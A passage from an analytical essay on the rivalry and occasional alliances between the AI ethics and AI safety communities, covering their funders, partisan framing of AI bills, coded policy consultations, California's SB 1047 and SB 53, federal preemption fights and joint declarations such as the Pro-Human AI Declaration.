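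Torres wrote that Yudkowsky had endorsed military strikes on data centres, even at the risk of nuclear war. Brennan answers that Yudkowsky was proposing an international treaty that would permit such strikes against countries that broke it, and that governments have weighed risks of this kind since 1945. Torres was right about the strikes and the nuclear risk but left out the treaty. The omission makes Yudkowsky seem more reckless than he was, but dismissing the accusation as a smear would obscure how drastic his proposal is.

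To show a devil shift, a study would need to compare people's beliefs about their opponents with the truth. Suppose ethics researchers guess that 60% of safety researchers consider discrimination unimportant, but a confidential survey of safety researchers finds that 10% do. The guess is 50 points too high. People misjudge all sorts of groups, so the study should also include questions about a neutral one, such as computer vision specialists. If ethics researchers guess 50% for that group and the true figure is 5%, the error is 45 points, and only the 5-point difference between the two errors suggests a devil shift. Safety researchers would answer the same questions about ethics researchers.

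The neutral group is needed because even insiders make such mistakes. In the survey, effective altruists underestimated how much their own community values a strong work ethic and the ability to collaborate, which isn't a devil shift because they weren't judging opponents.

Power is harder to measure because no survey can establish how much each community actually has. Researchers could ask legislative staff outside both communities which organisations changed a particular bill, check the answers against drafts and hearing records, and then ask each community to rate the other's influence on that bill. To test suspicions of malice, they could ask people to predict what their opponents will do, such as whether a safety group will oppose a hiring-discrimination bill, and wait for the vote. If the predictions come true, the suspicion was accurate. Such a study would have to look beyond academic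 papers, where open confrontation is rare.

### Who pays for each side

A competing explanation for the hostility is money. The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has directed over $4 billion in grants to all causes since 2014, according to its home page, as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*. Longterm Wiki also cites a LessWrong analysis that puts its spending on AI safety up to 2024 at about $336 million, or 12% of the total at that time. Effective-altruist money is therefore very important to AI safety, even though only a small part of it has gone to the field.

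Some of this funding trains people for government. *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, a notice on the effective altruism movement's website, advertises money from Coefficient Giving for projects that help society deal with advanced AI, and lists policy writing among the relevant skills. In October 2023, Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund, was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies.

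Foundations on the other side have now organised too. On 14 October 2025 ten of them, including Ford, Mozilla and Mellon, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million initiative. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) says it aims to give communities "beyond Silicon Valley" a stake in AI's future. The money covers the arts, labour, democracy, education and security, so only part of it will fund the ethics community's work.

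Much of that money was still only pledged when the first grants were announced. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* includes awards to 12 organisations working on subjects such as workers' rights and journalism. The MacArthur Foundation added $10 million of its own, announced in *$10 million to advance AI by and for people*. Humanity AI also funded the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016, so these foundations are willing to fund some groups with industry ties.

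bradleclerc argues that this money explains the split better than ideas do. When an ethics researcher says that extinction distracts from present harm, she is also telling progressive foundations why her work deserves the next grant. When a safety researcher dismisses ethics work as vague, he is showing his own funders the technical rigour they reward. Neither has to be insincere, because funders can simply choose the people who already think this way. A researcher who used the tools of AI safety to study racial bias inside a model might satisfy neither kind of funder.

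Humanity AI's $500 million is spread over five years, so it averages $100 million a year. That is less than the $130 million or more that bradleclerc expected Open Philanthropy to give to AI safety in 2025. bradleclerc describes the $500 million as about four times Open Philanthropy's annual spending on AI safety, but this compares five years of funding with one. bradleclerc also writes that a researcher who tries to do both kinds of work "basically doesn't exist", but the mixed papers that Roytburg and Miller found suggest otherwise. Silva's study also came out of a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics.

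Humanity AI's money cannot have started the quarrel, because ethics and safety researchers were already attacking each other in spring 2023, more than two years before it existed. But the money could help show what keeps the quarrel going. If the communities fight because they want the same grants, they should be friendlier now that each has its own large source of funding, but if bradleclerc is right that separate funders reward hostility, they should be at least as hostile as before. Researchers could test this by comparing how grant winners and narrowly rejected applicants write about the other community over the next few years.

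So far, the documents show who received money, but much less about what it changed. A fellow's salary shows that she worked in a congressional office. To show that she had influence, a researcher would have to find an amendment she drafted, or compare her office with one that wanted a fellow and didn't get one. Silva writes that the safety community shifted politics through "political and monetary influence", but the study measures conference papers and doesn't trace any grant to a law.

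Safety papers rose from 0.5% of papers at ten leading conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, catching up with ethics papers. The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled over the same years and their share stayed between 5% and 7%, although at the machine-learning and language conferences alone their share had fallen to 4.2% by 2025. Grants may have helped safety research grow, but it grew fastest just after the release of ChatGPT, which would have attracted researchers even without grants.

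### How AI bills became partisan

Legislators outside both communities have their own reasons to like or distrust a proposal. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied how US state legislators dealt with AI before most had a party line on it. In December 2021 they invited 7,355 legislators to take a survey, and about 2% responded (129 offices in 44 states). Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

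Democrats and Republicans agreed on general principles. Overall, 65% of respondents wanted to start regulating AI at once, with no significant difference between the parties. Asked to choose between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that AI's "social and ethical risks are a major concern", rather than that they would be easy to handle. The sample was so small that a ten-point gap between the parties could easily have gone undetected.

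Democrats and Republicans disagreed about regulation and police use of AI. Among Democrats, 67% preferred formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, and 51% thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. Republicans also ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did among the groups worth listening to. Both parties gave academics a similar rank as advisers on ethical and social questions.

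Jacobson and colleagues then followed four state efforts to regulate AI that became law. They looked for four things that might trigger party loyalty: how supporters defined the problem, what kind of rule they proposed, who spoke for or against it, and which policy area it seemed to belong to.

| Law | Main argument | Who took part | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: software that assesses defendants before trial | Racial bias at first, then secrecy | A trade group for bail insurers helped to draft it | Unanimous |
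| Illinois, 2019 and 2021: AI in hiring | Applicants' consent in 2019, reporting their race in 2021 | No witnesses at the 2019 House committee | Bipartisan, then some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021: insurance pricing | Racial discrimination | 12 advocacy groups in favour, insurers and chambers of commerce against, no academics | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022: face recognition by police and schools | Several risks, including bias | Six academics in favour, two witnesses against | Some Republicans in favour |

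In Idaho, the bill's supporters avoided a party fight by changing their argument. They first argued that the software could discriminate by race, but opponents denied any such bias. The bill's Republican sponsor then focused on secrecy, arguing that "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box". A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union told legislators about a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions. This made the bill look like a rule about government technology in general, which Republicans found easier to support than criminal justice reform.

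Jacobson and colleagues call it "subsystem shopping" when advocates choose the policy area where an issue has the best chance. Colorado's 2022 bill covered schools as well as the police, which helped keep it out of the usual argument about crime.

Such choices have drawbacks. Idaho's legislators agreed unanimously only after they removed the requirement that the software be free of bias. Bail insurers also had a reason to help, because software that lets more defendants go home without bail would reduce their business. Jacobson and colleagues warn of a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accept a weak rule as a first step while Republicans accept it hoping it will be the last. In Illinois, that agreement began to break down within two years.

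The four cases cannot show which trigger mattered most, because several changed at once. Colorado's second bill had different witnesses from the first, dealt with public bodies instead of private companies, and raised problems besides race. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that passed, which excludes any bills that failed because of party conflict. All their evidence predates ChatGPT's release.

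### What "ethics" and "safety" mean to each party

In the survey, Republicans did not object to the word "ethical". They began to vote against AI bills when supporters talked about racial bias, which Democrats already treated as their own issue. The ethics community has worked on racial bias from the start, so its best-known findings are also the most likely to divide a legislature.

President Trump made the partisan meaning of these labels explicit in July 2025 with his executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. He directed agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and the order described diversity, equity and inclusion as the main threat to that neutrality. One of its examples was an AI model that changed the race of historical figures in pictures. Ethics researchers could also describe that as a failure to test for bias, so in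 principle the same independent audit might satisfy both them and the order's supporters. But advocates will lose the support of some Republicans if they call it a fairness audit, and of most Democrats if they call it a defence against woke AI.

"Safety" became a partisan term mostly in Washington. The Biden administration had created an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice-President Vance said he had not come to discuss AI safety, adding, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity." Later that year the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but left it the job of testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

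But Republicans have not united behind acceleration. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, described four groups competing for President Trump's attention after he signed an order in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws. The accelerationists, who have allies in the White House, want few rules. Populists want to protect jobs, pro-family groups want to protect children, and security hawks want to keep American chips and models from China. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and a leader of the populists, called the dispute "by far the most brutal fight in Washington."

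Tim Estes, who runs a company that makes AI tools for children, told The Daily Signal that the last three groups have formed an alliance and represent more than 80% of Trump's base. He cited no poll for that figure. The accelerationists have more money. Andreessen's firm backed a $100 million political committee, Leading the Future, which has run advertisements in Texas and New York, two states that have passed AI laws.

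Some of these conservatives criticize transhumanism, as Gebru and Torres do. Gebru and Torres object to its links to eugenics, while Joe Allen and Daniel Cochrane fear what it would do to human nature. Allen, who wants states to obstruct the AI companies, wrote a book called *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*. Cochrane, of the Heritage Foundation, thinks the dispute is really about whether human beings are "completely material and ultimately programmable" or have souls. Despite these differences, Allen expects alliances between left and right, and suggested that the socialist senator Bernie Sanders might work with Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis.

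The Republican senator Marsha Blackburn has tried to bring the conservative groups together with a bill intended to protect "children, creators, conservatives, and communities". The ethics community also defends artists whose work AI companies have taken, and a Democrat could support much of what Blackburn says about them and about children. The bill would also create a single federal rulebook, which may put off people who trust the states more than Congress.

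## Where the dividing lines fall in consultations and bills

Organisations' lobbying reveals more about their political alliances than their members' papers do. Governments ask for comments before they write laws, legislators hear testimony, and committees record who supports or opposes a bill. Several research teams have coded this material, sorting each statement or document into categories to look for patterns. Researchers can find a split between the AI ethics and AI safety communities this way only if their categories can capture it, and few chose their categories with that split in mind.

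### Business on one side, everyone else on the other

From February to June 2020, the European Commission asked the public how it should regulate AI. Researchers analysed 505 responses from companies, universities, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and other bodies in the European Union. Respondents rated six worries about AI, including danger to safety, breaches of fundamental rights and discrimination, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). They also rated six mandatory requirements, such as human oversight and good training data. The table gives the estimated average rating for each kind of organisation.

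| Kind of organisation | Worries about AI | Mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGO | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses worried less than other groups and wanted looser rules, although they still rated mandatory requirements as important. This gap was wider in countries with a strong commercial AI sector. Technology companies did not differ significantly from other businesses in how strict they wanted the rules to be.

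The researchers assumed from the start that people disagree mainly about whether to favour innovation or protection, so they could not have discovered a second dividing line. They also averaged the ratings for six worries, so an NGO that gave 5 to discrimination and 3 to safety would get the same score as one that did the reverse. When they analysed each question separately, they got similar results, so businesses were less worried about both discrimination and safety. That puts people who worry about either one on the same side, but no question mentioned losing control of AI.

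In *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Lake (2026) found six groups in the same consultation. Lake used keyword rules to identify themes in 326 position papers, then used a program to group the papers by how much they emphasised each theme. The largest group, concerned with the technical design of regulation, mixed companies, universities and NGOs. NGOs made up 43.5% of a group focused on rights, but businesses and academic institutions each made up about 14.5%. One group focused on safety, but mainly the safety of medical devices and other products that already had their own regulators.

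These six groups are weak evidence because the program always produces as many groups as the researcher requests, and the rules classified only about 9% of the sentences. Still, the contrast with the other study shows that researchers can find one dividing line or six clusters in the same consultation, depending on whether they compare how people rate a list of worries or what people choose to write about.

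Studies of the United States have also found two sides. At a conference in Bologna in August 2025, researchers presented an analysis of AI policy under President Biden, using the Advocacy Coalition Framework. They described a coalition of "innovation regulationists", who wanted minimal rules, and one of "ethical regulationists", who wanted stricter controls. They concluded that the first had more influence, which helps explain why the country has so few binding rules. Safety advocates who want strict controls presumably belong to the second. But the researchers set out to examine two competing coalitions, so the lack of a third is weak evidence that safety advocates do not form their own.

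Wang (2024), in *Game changer*, drew a similar distinction using congressional testimony and AI manifestos from 2023, the year the dispute between the ethics and safety communities became public. "Pro-tech" groups talked about innovation and economic benefits, while "pro-rights" groups prioritized both human rights and safety. Wang found several distinct groups on each side, so neither was necessarily a single coalition.

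### Organisations that talk past each other

Lemke, Trein and Varone (2024), in *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem*, found more fragmentation than conflict in Germany. They coded 6,421 statements from November 2017 to November 2019, the year before and the year after the government adopted its national AI strategy. Of these, 2,081 came from parliament, 3,762 from a government consultation and 578 from two newspapers. They matched each statement to a policy area, such as health, labour or civil rights, and mapped the networks linking organisations to the areas they mentioned.

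Most organisations treated AI as a matter of technology and economic growth. Beyond that, they kept to their usual subjects. The Greens connected AI with the environment, the far-right AfD connected it with crime, and the health ministry talked only about health. Companies, business associations and scientists concentrated on technology and commerce. Lemke and colleagues saw no strong opposition between business groups and citizen groups, which mostly discussed different issues without responding to each other.

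Lemke and colleagues' method could hardly have produced any other result, although this one looks like the neglect that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found in research papers. They recorded who spoke, for which organisation, about which policy area and when, but not whether the speaker was for or against anything. If a trade union demanded a ban on AI in hiring and an employers' association demanded complete freedom to use it, the network would show both as interested in labour.

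Their list of policy areas also had no category for AI that escapes human control. A safety group's statements would probably have gone under technology or defence, and an ethics group's under civil rights or labour. The two groups would then have appeared far apart in the network even if they agreed, as scientists and environmental groups did in the US climate study.

The topics organisations raise also depend on the setting. The policy areas that participants emphasised in the consultation had a correlation of 0.9 with those in the government's strategy, compared with 0.51 for parliament. In a consultation, people are invited to comment on the government's own plans, so an ethics group answering questions about the most advanced models will write about those models even if it would rather discuss something else.

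### Separate labels for safety and the public interest

*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) analyzes 10,068 comments that the White House received in early 2025 about its planned AI Action Plan, using categories that could separate the two communities. A language model gave most comments two labels from a list of six worldviews. The list included "safety advocate", for people who prioritize long-term and catastrophic risks, and "public interest AI", for people who care most about rights, equity and who benefits. The other four worldviews were those of accelerationists, responsible AI advocates, supporters of open models and national security hawks.

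They also read 45 submissions closely. Anthropic wanted the government to require tests of dangerous models and to keep the AI Safety Institute. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wanted regular audits for bias. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wanted the public to be able to comment before government agencies buy AI systems. A single law could include all of these measures.

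The sharp disagreement was over preemption, in which a federal law cancels or bars state laws on the same subject. Google, Meta, OpenAI and several venture capital firms wanted Congress to replace a "patchwork" of state laws with one national approach, while the EFF pointed out that states had begun to address fairness. Carvão and colleagues call preemption a defining fault line between industry and civil society. They also found that civil society groups rejected national security as the main way to think about AI, which could cause friction with safety advocates who rely on security arguments.

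These conclusions depend more on the 45 submissions than on the 10,068. The researchers' "civil society" category included private individuals, PepsiCo and the US Chamber of Commerce, which supports preemption. A simple count therefore could not have shown such a clean division. They call the safety advocates "tightly knit", but their two examples are Anthropic and the chipmaker Intel, which mostly discussed secure hardware. In a trial, two language models agreed on the worldview labels only about 85% of the time.

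The researchers have published their data, so someone could count how many comments received both the "safety advocate" and "public interest AI" labels. Frequent overlap would suggest that many people hold both sets of concerns, while rare overlap would suggest two separate publics, though they might still support the same laws.

*The Stories We Govern By* also treats the communities as separate. It compares one text each from accelerationists, critical AI scholars and people worried about extinction. The scholars' text is from DAIR, Gebru's institute. The comparison shows how the three visions differ, but not whether organisations divide into these groups, because the researchers chose the groups themselves.

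### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

How organisations act on particular bills is better evidence of where they divide, because each has to decide whether a bill is worth its time, money and reputation. The EU AI Act, an early test, mostly regulates AI by use, with stricter rules for systems that select job applicants than for spam filters. That approach does not fit a general-purpose model, which thousands of companies can adapt to different uses.

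The two communities wanted similar things here, since in 2023 the Center for AI Safety had endorsed AI Now's demands on liability and training data.

The final Act addresses concerns of both communities. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data, with exceptions for some open models. Gebru and colleagues had demanded much the same in their reply to the pause letter. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act defines systemic risk to include harm to fundamental rights as well as to public safety, so a regulator could use the same clause to ask about discrimination and about weapons.

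Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* goes further and claims that both communities supported the Act. But its writer, a member of the safety community who was appealing for an alliance, names no ethics organisation that backed these particular clauses. The article gives better evidence about their opponents. It cites a finding by Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates lobbying, that two thirds of the meetings members of the European Parliament held about AI in 2023 were with companies and trade associations. OpenAI lobbied to weaken the Act while saying publicly that it wanted regulation.

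The article also suggests that companies can exploit the quarrel. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, argued that people should worry about current problems instead of "speculative future risks", which is close to what many ethics researchers say. Transformer suspects that Meta wanted to keep the two communities fighting. But Clegg may have believed what he said, and the article gives no evidence that his argument changed any votes.

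Legal drafting may have made agreement easier. Lake found that the Act's text reflected claims about oversight and administrative duties more clearly than broad moral claims. A law sets out what a company must do and can leave out most of the reasons. People who disagree about which harm matters most can therefore support the same duty to test a model, as long as they don't also have to agree on a preamble.

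### Two California bills on catastrophic risk

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, introduced in California in 2024, was much closer to the safety community's agenda. It covered future models that would take more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in computing power to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), developers would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut a model down before training it. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. From 2028, they would also have needed a certificate from an independent auditor.

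Under the bill, discrimination did not count as critical harm, however many people it affected, so ethics researchers had little to gain from the main clauses. Yet only one of the bill's three sponsors, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, was mainly a safety organisation. The others were Encode Justice, a youth group that began by campaigning against algorithms in bail decisions, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic power.

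The sponsors gave different reasons for supporting the bill. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told KQED that people could support it without finding it plausible that AI would wake up and kill everyone, because hackers or hostile states might use AI to attack infrastructure or design biological weapons. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said in a statement from Senator Wiener's office that she wanted to hold large technology companies accountable for their "outsized influence and unchecked power". Legal scholars call this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people accept the same measure for different, even incompatible, reasons.

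The bill also proposed a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which would give universities and others access to the kind of computing power that mostly large companies have. People could support this part of the bill without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe, so it gave the alliance something concrete to work for.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists technology companies and labour organisations among supporters. Geoffrey Hinton also backed the bill, calling for "legislation with real teeth", according to Senator Wiener's office. The opponents the two committees named were industry associations. The California Chamber of Commerce called the bill fundamentally flawed in its *Floor Alert* (2024) and preferred a national approach, pointing to voluntary commitments that many of its members had made to the White House. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

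Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks but does not set a standard they must meet. Developers must also report critical incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who warn about serious dangers.

| Group | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety organisations | Center for AI Safety Action Fund (sponsor); the Future Society | Secure AI Project (sponsor); other safety groups |
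| Economic power and youth groups | Economic Security California Action; Encode Justice (both sponsors) | The same two sponsors |
| Other supporters | Technology companies; labour organisations | Civil society; labour organisations; Anthropic |
| Opponents | California Chamber of Commerce; TechNet; Chamber of Progress | Silicon Valley Leadership Group; Chamber of Progress |
| Opposed unless amended | – | California Chamber of Commerce; TechNet; Computer & Communications Industry Association |
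| Outcome | Vetoed | Became law |

Two of the first bill's three sponsors also sponsored the second, which is modest evidence of lasting coordination. Neither AI Now nor DAIR sponsored either bill, but they may still have favored them, since sponsoring a bill takes far more work than supporting it.

Wiener and his colleagues compromised with industry. To meet opponents' concerns, they removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the strictest rules from $100 million to $500 million. Independent audits are among the measures that ethics and safety advocates can most easily both support, but business opposition was enough to remove the requirement without a dispute between the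 two groups.

SB 53 kept some features that matter to the ethics community. The group planning CalCompute has 14 members, including three from labour organisations and three drawn from ethicists, consumer advocates and similar groups. Through these seats they can influence public computing power, but not what Anthropic or OpenAI may release.

The California Senate passed SB 53 by 37–0 in May 2025, and the Assembly passed it by 45–7 in September. The Senate voted before Wiener and his colleagues made the concessions to industry, so those concessions cannot explain why its vote was unanimous.

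### The attempt to bar state AI laws

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes the alliance against this moratorium as "almost impossibly broad". It included safety groups, child safety campaigners, trade unions and right-wing populists.

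A moratorium makes such an alliance easier because it threatens laws that each group wants. A safety group might want to save a bill on catastrophic risk, a civil rights group a law on biased insurance pricing, and parents a rule on chatbots for children. They could all oppose the moratorium without agreeing on which of these mattered most, but to pass a new law together they would have to agree on what it should contain.

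The same month, AI Now helped organise a rival to the White House's new AI strategy. More than 90 organisations, including trade unions, environmental justice groups and consumer groups, launched this "People's AI Action Plan", according to the AI Now Institute's *White House unveils sweeping plan to win global AI race through deregulation*. They called the government's approach "a massive handout to the tech industry". The complaint was about corporate power, but a safety advocate who distrusts the race between AI companies could make it too.

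In March 2026, just after the White House published a plan for light regulation, conservative groups and campaigners for children's online safety launched the Alliance for a Better Future to push for stricter AI rules. According to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026), the coalition started with polling, money and publicity campaigns. By then, many of the people demanding stricter rules belonged to neither the ethics nor the safety community, so a study of only those two would have missed much of the opposition to preemption.

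### Why safety groups rejected a federal safety bill

The safety community gave up little by opposing the moratorium, because the moratorium offered nothing in return. In 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed an exchange in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have preempted many state laws on AI development. In return, it would have created a more easily enforced federal version of the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI. It would also have strengthened and increased funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests advanced models.

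Prominent safety groups rejected the draft. Leicht writes that they called it a case of industry capture and said preemption was a nonstarter. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading safety group, ran advertisements against Trahan. They attacked preemption and linked it to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, but did not discuss what the draft would do for safety. One ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

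Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks the groups wanted to defeat a premature deal because they expected public worry and new state laws to bring a better offer from Congress. In Leicht's view, they also wanted to keep the allies they had made in the fight against the moratorium, most of whom would never give up state laws in return for narrow rules on advanced AI.

Leicht considers both bets reasonable but sees significant downsides. A politician who cares about AI safety but disagrees with the groups about copyright, privacy or technology regulation might conclude that proposing any compromise will lead to hostile advertisements. Only a few safety organisations have the money and contacts to influence Congress, and most of them have made the same bets. Leicht would like more groups with different strategies, even if they sometimes fight each other.

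The groups argue that a deal needs to survive politically as well as have good terms. As Leicht presents the argument, Democrats will lead technology regulation, and no Democrat can build a majority against labour, child safety groups, industry and public opinion all at once. On this view, a safety group that abandoned its allies for a deal would soon lose their support and still have no law.

How much the safety groups gave up by opposing the draft depends on its chances of passing. Leicht admits that it was probably never going to pass. Suppose it had a 5% chance with their support and a 2% chance without it. Their opposition then reduced the chance of a federal safety law by three percentage points, and the chance of losing many state laws by the same amount. The benefit of passing the draft was also limited because California already regulates the largest developers, so it would mainly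 have added enforcement, money for testing and a national standard.

A better argument for Leicht's view starts from the groups' own beliefs about how fast AI will progress. Anyone who thinks dangerous systems might arrive within a year or two should give up a lot to get a law now, since a better one in 2029 could be too late, while someone who expects change to take decades can wait. Safety advocates generally expect faster progress than ethics advocates do, so by their own reckoning they lose more by waiting.

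But the same people accepted limited preemption in California. SB 53 bars cities and counties from regulating catastrophic risk from advanced models, and its sponsors continued to support it. Few people depended on such local rules, whereas many of the safety groups' allies depend on state laws. The objection to the federal draft seems to have been partly about how much legal protection would be lost and who would lose it.

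### The bills before Congress in December 2026

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on advanced AI, Transformer reported that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would not override stronger state laws, and none had passed.

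| Proposal | Distinctive features |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised), from Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Places government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for some unintended actions by their models |

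The offers on preemption had improved in the way the safety groups had hoped, but their campaign may not have caused the change, since public concern was rising and AI systems were advancing quickly over the same months. The groups' strategy has also not yet succeeded. A proposal that leaves state laws alone gives industry less reason to support it, and Leicht expects any AI bill to need 60 votes in the Senate.

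The three proposals differ in how easily the two communities could support them together. Both communities demanded liability for developers in 2023, so that part of the SAFE AI Act should be the easiest. Requiring approval before release gives the government power over who may publish a model, so people who value open models have good reason to resist it. They might include ethics advocates who fear concentrated power and safety advocates who distrust the current government.

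### Opposition or indifference

In California, the committees named only business associations as opponents of the bills. If the ethics and safety communities opposed each other in lawmaking, the records would show an ethics organisation registering against a bill on catastrophic risk, or a safety organisation testifying against bias audits. Either might also ask for an amendment to weaken a clause the other favoured.

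Some critics object to the safety community's influence on policy priorities, which is different from opposing a specific bill. Transformer reports that the computer scientists Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Deborah Raji accused safety advocates of drawing attention in Washington away from problems such as algorithmic bias. A legislator could take their complaint seriously and still vote for a bill on biological weapons, as long as a bill on bias also got a hearing.

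Indifference is harder to identify because an organisation can stay silent for many reasons. It may have too few staff to review every bill. It may dislike a bill but not want to help the companies that oppose it, or it may have no view. DAIR's absence from SB 53's sponsors is consistent with any of these explanations.

Researchers could narrow down the reasons for an organisation's silence on a bill by comparing two bills in the same legislature and year. In 2025, for example, California legislators considered both SB 53 and AB 1018, a bill about automated decisions in areas such as employment and housing. An organisation that registered a position on AB 1018 but not on SB 53 was clearly able to take part, so its silence on SB 53 would suggest indifference or caution. If safety groups registered on SB 53 but ignored AB 1018, the indifference would be mutual. A group's support for both bills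 would be evidence of a wider coalition, especially if the group helped to draft amendments to each.

The Trahan–Obernolte draft came closest to setting the two communities against each other, because it offered safety rules in exchange for giving up state laws that others wanted to keep. But the dispute that followed was mostly within the safety community, between people who wanted the deal and people who stood by their allies. Congress could present a harder choice with a bill that preserved state laws on catastrophic risk but cancelled those on discrimination in hiring. Such a bill would give safety groups what they wanted while removing laws the ethics community values. If safety groups opposed it anyway, that would be much stronger evidence of a coalition than their opposition to a moratorium that threatened both communities.

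## Joint letters and declarations

Two years before the pause letter, Stix and Maas (2021) argued in *Bridging the Gap* that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its future ones could work together on policy without first settling their differences. Since autumn 2025, safety groups have signed joint texts with trade unions, churches, consumer groups and conservative broadcasters, and human rights groups have called for a halt to the most advanced AI.

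### Agreeing on a measure but not on the reasons

The sponsors of SB 1047 had an incompletely theorised agreement, an idea Stix and Maas took from constitutional law. The governments that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 also had one, since they agreed on a list of rights despite very different ideas about where rights come from.

Such an agreement makes sense when people share an urgent practical problem and are unlikely to settle their disagreement soon. The AI dispute fits fairly well, since Congress will vote on a bill before anyone has worked out how much future people count. Stix and Maas acknowledge that they assume the problem is urgent. Someone who thought governments had decades to act would have good reason to settle the disagreement first.

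They suggested four subjects on which the communities might agree: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules for military AI, protection against disinformation, and limits on technology that covertly steers how people think and behave. An ethics advocate might want to limit that technology to stop companies from exploiting personal data, while a safety advocate might fear that a government would use it to make its own values permanent. Both could support a law requiring operators to disclose such systems.

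Stix and Maas also appeal to history. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel among nanotechnology researchers turned into a caricature in the media, and the field missed a chance to get politicians interested in responsible development. By contrast, scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals, built relationships with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. But a few cases chosen to illustrate a point cannot show that unity caused the success, and the opponents of missile defences all wanted the same thing for much the same reason.

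An agreement of this kind may collapse when a new question comes up, because the partners never discussed their reasons and nobody knows where their agreement ends. Settling early on one policy may also cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. Stix and Maas think the worst outcome is agreement on vague values such as "responsible AI development", which ends the debate about principles without producing a policy.

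### What people have signed

In September 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. It warned of engineered pandemics and mass unemployment alongside systematic human rights violations.

A month later, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in". More than 800 people had signed when the press first reported it, according to People Matters. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and UN human rights chief. Steve Bannon also signed. The Star's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) described this as a sign of growing unease about AI on the populist right.

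*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) took more joint work. Its supporters wrote it over several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it, according to the institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). They agreed on 33 principles, including no legal personhood for AI, labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot, and criminal liability for executives whose companies cause certain egregious harms. The 42 organisations that endorsed it include a trade union institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and PauseAI. Individual supporters include Bannon, Yoshua Bengio and Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute.

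Supporters of the declaration gave different reasons for it. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to replace human beings and their families. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, talked about harm to children, lost jobs and the power of a few billionaires. The campaign group Ekō is collecting a million signatures through its page *Pro Human Declaration*, which warns that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, an early supporter of the Future of Life Institute, are infiltrating government.

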